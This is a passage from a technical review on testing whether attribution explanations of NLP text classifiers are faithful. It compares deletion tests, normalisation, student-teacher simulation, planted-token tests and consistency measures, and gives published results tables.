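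One check used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless inputs first. Deleting inputs in that order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, as if the ranking were good. When the model was retrained, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

However, ROAR tests a different classifier from the one that produced the explanation. Suppose the original classifier relies on Marta Quill's signature, and its attribution correctly ranks her name first. When the name is deleted from every review, a new classifier learns to use the praise instead, and its accuracy hardly changes. ROAR would then make a correct explanation look wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that redundant inputs are a problem. They suggest testing several amounts of deletion and looking for a sudden drop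 in accuracy. This would help only once the deletions also include the praise.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop) blurred the attribution maps of images before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because it makes the test delete compact patches. On photographs of birds, retrained classifiers reached 71% accuracy with half of the pixels deleted at random, but only 28% with one random rectangle of the same size deleted. The experiments used only images, but if text behaves similarly, explanations that highlight whole phrases would have an unfair advantage over those that highlight scattered words.

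### Training with gaps from the start

A remedy that takes less computation is to include damaged texts in the original training. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe a 2021 proposal by Hase, Xie and Bansal to add randomly masked copies of every training text. F-Fidelity, a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues that Basu and Chakraborty discuss, instead fine-tunes an existing classifier on altered texts.

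Fine-tuning produces a different classifier. Basu and Chakraborty point out that its results show whether an explanation would be faithful if the classifier had learned to handle gaps, whereas an audit should test the classifier people use. This objection doesn't apply if the developer trains with masked copies from the beginning and then deploys that classifier. A researcher studying the auxiliary task could train classifiers this way both with and without the task. But the masked copies might change which words a classifier relies on, for example by teaching it to use several clues in case one is missing. Random masking will also rarely remove every word of praise from a review, so a text that has lost all its most important words may still be unusual compared with the training data.

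### Better scores for the same explanations

Because texts with deleted words look different from ordinary ones, a classifier can treat them differently. Hsia and colleagues built a system that exploits this, using a BERT model trained to recognise whether a text is an ordinary review, a rationale on its own, or a review without its rationale. For ordinary reviews, the system returns the original classifier's prediction. It sets the probability of the predicted label to 1 for a rationale alone and to 0 for a review without its rationale.

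On film reviews, the predictions and explanations for complete texts stayed the same, as did the F1 of 92.4. Comprehensiveness changed enormously:

| Explanation | Original classifier | With the added system |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words with the added system scored far better than LIME without it.

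Some training objectives may unintentionally push a classifier toward similar behavior. For example, Resck and colleagues' contrastive loss trains the classifier to score isolated rationales highly. This should improve its sufficiency on similar rationales even if it processes full reviews exactly as before. The RTP avoids this particular problem because its training on altered texts adjusts only the word scores.

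Masked training does not prevent manipulation either. Jethani and colleagues use a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts, partly to catch extractors that encode the label. But Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways to encode the label that still get optimal scores from this evaluator.

### Comparing two classifiers

To test whether the auxiliary task makes explanations more faithful, a researcher has to compare classifiers trained with and without it, but the raw scores of two classifiers are not on the same scale.

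One reason is that both scores depend on the classifier's confidence. Hsia and colleagues point out that if a classifier gives the full text a probability of *c*, comprehensiveness cannot exceed *c*, and sufficiency cannot fall below *c* − 1. Suppose deleting the rationale lowers one classifier's probability from 0.90 to 0.40 and another's from 0.60 to 0.15. The first has the higher comprehensiveness, 0.50 against 0.45, although its probability fell by only 56% and the second's fell by 75%. Training on rationales may well change a classifier's confidence, which alone would change the scores.

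The number of words a classifier uses also matters. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two simple models that add up the weights of four inputs. The weights are the exact contributions of the inputs, so both explanations are perfect:

| Weights, largest first | Total fall after each deletion | Average comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
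| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second model scores better only because it depends mainly on one input. An auxiliary task that teaches a classifier to concentrate on a few marked words could raise its score in the same way, without making its explanations more accurate. Normalising by a blank input would not remove this effect, because both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0 and the scores stay at 0.75 and 0.90.

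Redundant words have a similar effect. If either of two words of praise is enough for a prediction, deleting one of them doesn't change the prediction, so even the best possible ranking gets a lower score.

Real classifiers differ greatly in the scores they can reach. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible average comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare such scores across models, including Chrysostomou and Aletras's SALOSS paper and Resck and colleagues' work on plausibility. Edin and colleagues suspect that counting deletions until the prediction changes, as in the SALOSS test, has the same fault, because if a classifier relies on fewer words, its prediction will change after fewer deletions.

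Their solution is to find the best and worst scores that any ranking of the words could get from the same classifier on the same text:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both simple models now get a comprehensiveness of 1, as they should. The limits are hard to find because even a 12-word text has 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which extends only the most promising orders at each step. With BERT, this took about a minute for 100 words and ten minutes for 512 tokens. Keeping five orders at each step was enough on most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000.

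Normalisation often changed which classifier looked most faithful. On AG News, ranking classifiers by raw and by normalised comprehensiveness gave a rank correlation of only 0.25. Ranking attribution methods on the same classifier gave correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 across all five datasets. Raw scores are therefore fairly safe for choosing an attribution method, but not for judging a change in training. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when two classifiers differ only in their random seeds. But the limits used for normalising still come from texts with missing words, so the problem of unfamiliar input remains.

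A correction that takes much less computation uses random words. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the score for a random attribution, so values above 1 are better than chance. This adjusts for classifiers that are sensitive to any deletion, but the ratio becomes unstable when random deletions have almost no effect. In Hsia and colleagues' film-review experiment, LIME's ratio would be 0.38 / 0.01 = 38, and would fall to 19 if the random score were 0.02. Win rates avoid this division, but they don't show by how much an explanation beats random words.

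### What sufficiency measures

A good sufficiency score does not show that a classifier relied on the rationale. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The acting is superb. Marta Quill" a 0.97 probability of being positive, and gives the rationale "superb" alone 0.94. Sufficiency is the difference, 0.03, which is a very good score. But if the classifier relies on the signature, the probability may still be 0.96 after "superb" is deleted. Comprehensiveness is then only 0.01, because the classifier didn't need the word to make its prediction.

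Kamp and colleagues studied the sufficiency of human rationales, expecting that if the words people marked were enough for a classifier, training its attention on them would help. Across six datasets, the correlation for BERT was in the expected direction (−0.49) but not significant (*p* = 0.33), and for the other three models it was weak or absent. Sufficiency also did not predict how well a model could learn to find the marked words.

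They then compared the texts with the highest and lowest 10% of sufficiency values. A high value means that the classifier loses confidence when the rest of the text is deleted, so they expected worse predictions on the high-value texts. But on the task where attention training had helped it most, each model was more accurate on those texts than on the low-value ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for BERT, 75 for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

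Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency tracks the influence of the text outside the rationale, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". Its link with correct predictions may partly come from how it is calculated. They illustrate sufficiency with the probability of the correct label, which is usually already low when a classifier gets a text wrong. That probability can't fall much further when the context is deleted, so sufficiency is likely to be low or negative. Their broader point still holds, because the score depends on how the rationale and its context interact. The same human rationales gave mostly positive values for BERT and negative ones for ModernBERT.

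### Scores on texts from another source

One might expect explanations to become less faithful when a classifier meets unfamiliar kinds of text. In a later study, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found that the scores often improve instead. The table shows a BERT classifier trained on Yelp reviews. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, and DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a blank input. The last three columns are normalised comprehensiveness, averaged over several cut-offs:

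| Test texts | F1 | Random words | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (in-domain) | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLift's advantage over random words is 0.04 in every row, so its apparent gain in faithfulness outside the training domain probably comes from the classifier becoming more sensitive to any deletion. Scaled attention's advantage over random words grows from 0.08 to 0.15 on IMDB but does not grow on SST.

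The random score rose in 10 of the 12 out-of-domain tests, even though Chrysostomou and Aletras had normalised all the scores by a blank input. In some cases, random words beat real attributions. When a classifier trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27, ordinary attention 0.22 and DeepLift 0.25. Scaled attention scored 0.51 and beat random words in every test. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution out of domain only if it beats random words on the same texts.

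## Which tests avoid deleting words?

Deletion tests depend on how a classifier handles text with missing words, but other tests leave the text intact. Some check whether explanations help someone predict the classifier's labels. Others check whether explanations identify a word known to decide the label.

### Teaching another model

Pruthi and colleagues compare explanations to what an admissions committee might tell future applicants. An applicant can study past applications and their outcomes to guess how the committee decides. If the committee also gives good explanations of those decisions, the applicant should predict new ones more accurately.

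Their experiment with a BERT teacher and its students, which included the random-word control, puts this idea into practice. One copy of each student learns only from the teacher's predictions, while another also learns from the words that an attribution method picked out. Both then label new texts without any explanations:

agreement = share of new texts on which student and teacher predict the same label

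value of the explanations = agreement with explanations in training − agreement without them

If the two students match the teacher on 939 and 915 of 1,000 new reviews, the explanations are worth 2.4 percentage points.

Withholding the explanations at test time prevents them from revealing the teacher's answer through a code. In the example of the trivial words, a student that saw the marks on each new review could work out the teacher's label from the position of the marks. Pruthi and colleagues also restrict explanations to words from the text, because otherwise the perfect explanation would be a complete copy of the teacher's parameters.

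The table gives the gains for all seven attribution methods in percentage points, from 1,000 reviews for the student with trained attention and 4,000 for the two with a word head. Layer conductance applies the idea of integrated gradients to units inside the network, and the gradient norm is the length of a word's gradient vector. The last column gives the deletion score for the same attributions:

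| Attribution | BERT, trained attention | BERT, word head | BiLSTM, word head | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +2.4 | +2.4 | +7.0 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.1 | +0.9 | +7.7 | 0.17 |
| Layer conductance | +0.8 | +0.5 | +8.4 | 0.24 |
| DeepLift | +0.5 | −1.6 | +3.7 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | +0.2 | +0.8 | +5.9 | 0.06 |
| Gradient norm | +0.1 | +0.7 | +6.2 | 0.11 |
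| LIME | −0.2 | +0.4 | +6.0 | 0.32 |
| Random words | −0.9 | +0.5 | +4.7 | 0.04 |

Attention explanations rank first for both BERT students. They also help the BiLSTM, which has no attention mechanism, so their benefit doesn't come only from one of the BERT students training its attention. LIME has the best deletion score but is among the weakest teachers. Pruthi and colleagues attribute that score to LIME learning from texts with missing words, much like those in the deletion test.

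The ranking depends on the student model. Across all pairs of students and training methods, the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.95 among BiLSTM students that differed only in settings such as size and learning rate. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over a varied set of students.

A more serious weakness is that an explanation can help the student without describing the teacher. The teacher in this experiment labeled 93.5% of reviews correctly, so anything that teaches the student about sentiment will also help it imitate the teacher. If the teacher relied on Marta Quill's signature, an explainer that marked "superb" would still help the student predict most of the teacher's labels. The explainer's mistake would show up mainly in reviews where the praise and the signature point to different labels, so agreement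 on the teacher's errors would be worth reporting separately.

### Explanations trained to teach

The same score can serve as a training objective. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) introduced an explainer that combines the scores of a classifier's 48 attention heads, with one adjustable weight per head. First, the student takes a training step towards matching the teacher's predictions and explanations. The explainer's weights then change in the direction that would bring the updated student's predictions closer to the teacher's on other reviews, for which the student has no explanations. The teacher stays fixed.

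These are the students' rates of agreement with the teacher in percent, each the median of five training runs:

| Explanations in training | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, all heads weighted equally | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Learned explainer | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

The student learned more from 500 reviews with the learned explainer than from 2,000 reviews without explanations. Although the explainer was not trained on any human marks, its explanations also agreed better with them, ranking a marked word above an unmarked one 73% of the time, compared with 68% for equally weighted attention.

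Fernandes and colleagues take this as evidence that helping a student is a good proxy for plausibility. It may be a worse proxy for faithfulness, because words that make sense to people are likely to teach a student about sentiment whether or not the teacher uses them. They caution against judging explanations by this score alone. The caution applies especially to their own explainer, which was trained to raise the score.

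### A student or a judge

A language model can also act as the student without training, by reading an explanation and predicting what the explained model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared this approach with training a student. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted the explained model's answer to the second question, with or without seeing that model's explanation of its first answer. To test the training approach, they trained a small Qwen model to imitate the explained model's answers, with or without the explanations as an additional training target.

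The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the percentage of exactly correct predictions. The "most influential sentence" is the part of the passage to which an attribution method gave the highest score:

| Explanation | Model explained | Gain for the judge | Gain for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | Llama-3-8B | +16.9 | −1.0 |
| Most influential sentence | Mistral-7B | +9.9 | 0.0 |
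| Most influential sentence | Qwen2.5-7B | +14.7 | +0.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Llama-3-8B | +24.0 | +15.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Mistral-7B | +18.4 | +3.3 |

The attribution explanations look very useful in the first test and useless in the second. Hong and Roth point out that using an explanation immediately is different from learning from it. A simpler possible reason is that the judge's prompts contain both questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence may supply facts that the judge needs for the second question. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised the judge's score for Llama by 4.5 points. The student always had the passage, so quoting a sentence from it added little.

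Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Qwen's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 22.8 points, nearly as much as Llama's own reasoning did, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. This swap is a useful control for any test of whether explanations help someone predict a model's answers.

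### Planting a word that decides the label

Testers can know the right explanation in advance if they build the reason for the label into the training data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with made-up tokens that never occur in real text. They copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each copy's label by a rule, ignoring what the text said. The copies made the training set 20% larger. There were three rules:

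- **Single token:** one made-up token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens decide the label, but only if a third made-up token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

For the two rules that involve pairs of tokens, the researchers also inserted only one token of the pair into some ordinary texts and left those texts' labels unchanged, so the classifier had to learn the combination.

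Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the planted tokens. On new texts labelled by the rule, every classifier was at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers of the same design trained only on the original data were 50% accurate on these texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

An attribution method passes if it ranks the planted tokens highest. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method placed at the top, looking at one token for the first rule and two for the others. The texts are from SST-2, and the LSTM is a BiLSTM:

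| Attribution | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm is almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it finds only about half of the tokens in the two harder tests. Gradient × input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Small details of a method can also affect its results greatly. The first two rows use the same gradients, but the norm measures the length of each word's gradient vector, while the mean averages the numbers in the vector, so positive and negative ones cancel out.

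These results also conflict with those of the student test, in which the gradient norm was one of the weaker methods for BERT. The planting test requires a method to find one or two tokens that completely determine the label, whereas a student benefits from a broad selection of words that often matter.

The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) values planted cues because they provide a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on, which human rationales cannot. But planted cues are unusually easy to find. A made-up token that always decides the label doesn't share its influence with other words, whereas Marta Quill's signature shares it with the praise around it and occasionally appears under a bad review. A method that finds planted tokens may therefore still miss weaker influences, though one that misses them is clearly unreliable for that classifier. Bastings and colleagues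 report only one training run per classifier, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Confidence and consistency

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) evaluate explanations on five properties in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. Two are measured by agreement with human marks and by a deletion test. The other three compare attributions with the classifier's confidence or its internal activations, the numbers its units produce for a text.

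**Confidence indication** measures how well the word scores predict the classifier's confidence. Many attribution methods can score a word separately for each label. If "superb" scores 0.7 for "positive" and −0.5 for "negative", the difference is 1.2. With two labels, the test adds up these differences over the whole text and uses logistic regression to predict the classifier's confidence *p* from the total:

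error = average of | *p* − predicted confidence |

A smaller error is better. On e-SNLI, BERT was so often confident that even random scores gave an error of only 0.087. After Atanasova and colleagues repeated low-confidence examples to balance the data, the errors were 0.276 for random scores, 0.259 for the gradient norm and 0.158 for Shapley sampling. Shapley sampling has an advantage on this test because it computes its scores from changes in the classifier's output.

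**Rationale consistency** compares different classifiers on the same text. They share an architecture but start from different random parameters, and some are left untrained so that there are also very dissimilar pairs. For classifiers *A* and *B* and text *x*, the test measures

consistency = rank correlation of | activations of *A* − activations of *B* | with | word scores for *A* − word scores for *B* |

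over all texts *x*. If two classifiers process a text similarly, their explanations should be similar, and if they process it differently, the explanations should differ too. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) lists the results for a transformer. On e-SNLI, the correlation was 0.52 for LIME, 0.31 for Shapley sampling and about 0 for random scores. On tweets, LIME's correlation fell to 0.11 and Shapley sampling's was 0.26.

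**Dataset consistency** makes the same comparison for pairs of texts given to one classifier. If two texts produce similar activations, they should receive similar explanations. Atanasova and colleagues compared 2,000 pairs with high word overlap and 2,000 random pairs from each dataset, and found low to moderate correlations. Differences in word scores are harder to interpret here, because the third word of one text has no natural counterpart in the other.

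A stable explanation can still be wrong. If five classifiers all rely on Marta Quill's name, a method that always marks adjectives will give the same wrong explanation for each. Using a correlation avoids rewarding this sameness, but it doesn't ensure that the method marks the right words. An explainer that always marked "The" and scored it with the classifier's average activation would get a perfect result for consistency, because its scores would differ exactly as much as the activations do. If it used the classifier's confidence as the score instead, it would get a perfect result for confidence indication. Testing these properties can reveal scores that have little to do with the model, but it can't show that a particular word mattered.

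### People as students

People can also take the student's place. Pruthi and colleagues divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups, which received explanations from attention, LIME or random words. Each worker saw 40 reviews with explanations of the classifier's predictions, then guessed its predictions for 20 other reviews without explanations.

The classifier was right so often that workers could have predicted its answers well just by judging the sentiment themselves. The researchers therefore chose reviews so that the classifier got about half of them wrong. Someone who always recognised the true sentiment would then match the classifier only about half the time.

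Workers guessed correctly 68% of the time after seeing LIME explanations, 69% after attention and 75% after random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the results give no reason to think that random words helped more. If the groups were equal in size, each percentage comes from only ten people and 200 guesses, so the study could have missed even a fairly large benefit.

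Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people struggle to learn a model's behaviour from a few fixed examples, and that people's own ideas about sentiment interfere. An earlier study by Hase and Bansal, which gave people 16 or 32 examples, also found no significant differences between explanation methods. Pruthi and colleagues suggest letting people query the model with their own texts. Someone who suspected that the model relied on the signature could then change the name and see whether the prediction changed.

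### When attribution methods disagree

If several methods marked the same words, their agreement might seem to confirm the explanation. In practice they rarely agree. Pruthi and colleagues compared the top 10% of words from each of their seven methods on the same classifier. Random selections would overlap by 0.10. These are some of the actual overlaps:

| Pair of methods | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Layer conductance and integrated gradients | 0.49 |
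| Attention and gradient norm | 0.30 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.24 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.15 |
| LIME and gradient × input | 0.11 |

The average overlap across all 21 pairs of methods is 0.21. In a 250-word review, two methods that each mark 25 words would typically share about five of them, compared with two or three by chance. The highest overlap is between two closely related methods.

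Attribution methods can disagree about the word a developer cares about. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient norm gives "eastwood" the highest score in a sentence, LIME and gradient × input both give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer checking whether the classifier associates certain names with a label could find support for either answer. Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods define importance differently.

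Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, because similar methods can make the same mistake. In the planted-cue tests on BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients starting from an all-zero vector had identical scores on all nine combinations of dataset and rule, and both found only 29% to 59% of the planted tokens. The gradient norm found at least 87% in every combination, so a majority vote among these three methods would often have rejected the right answer.

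### Testing a word head

A word head differs from an attribution method because its scores are learned from marked examples and not computed from the classifier's decision. Most of these tests can still score its output, but many would let an unfaithful head pass:

| Test | Can it score a word head? | How an unfaithful head could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student | yes | sensible marks teach the student about the task |
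| Planted cue | yes, with care over the word labels | the head marks any unusual token |
| Confidence indication | only if the head scores words separately for each label | the shared encoder passes on the confidence |
| Consistency across models or texts | yes | the head computes its scores from some of the activations that the test compares |
| People predicting labels | yes | the marks reveal the true label, which the classifier usually predicts |
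| Agreement with attributions | yes | the attributions are wrong in the same way |

The consistency tests are probably the least informative for a word head. If two texts produce similar final vectors, the head will give them similar marks even if the label head relies on something else. Hajialigol and colleagues tested XAI-CLASS on the diagnostic properties by scoring six standard attribution methods, but they did not score the words that its own word task predicts.

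The student test is a poor choice on its own for a head trained on human marks. Human highlights already helped students classify film reviews, so a head that imitates them well should help too, whatever its classifier relies on. Adding the swap from Hong and Roth's experiment would make the test more useful. If marks from a head attached to a different classifier help the student just as much, the benefit depends little on the classifier being explained.

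Planting a cue in the training texts is the most direct test, provided that the word labels don't decide the result in advance. The explanation head will learn to mark the planted token if the developer marks it in those texts, even if the label head doesn't use it, and will learn to skip the token if the developer leaves it unmarked. To avoid this, the developer can switch off the explanation loss for the planted texts, so that they train only the label. The developer can then confirm that the label follows the planted token and check which words the explanation head marks in new texts. If it marks the words of praise but not the token, its marks don't show what determined the label.

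A head might also mark the token simply because it is unusual. The developer can rule this out by planting a second made-up token that is equally common but unrelated to the label. A head that reflects the decision should mark the first token and not the second.

The same classifier can also help choose an attribution method. A method that finds the planted token is a better candidate for checking the head on ordinary texts, where nobody knows the right answer. For a BERT classifier, the gradient norm would be a sensible method to try first.
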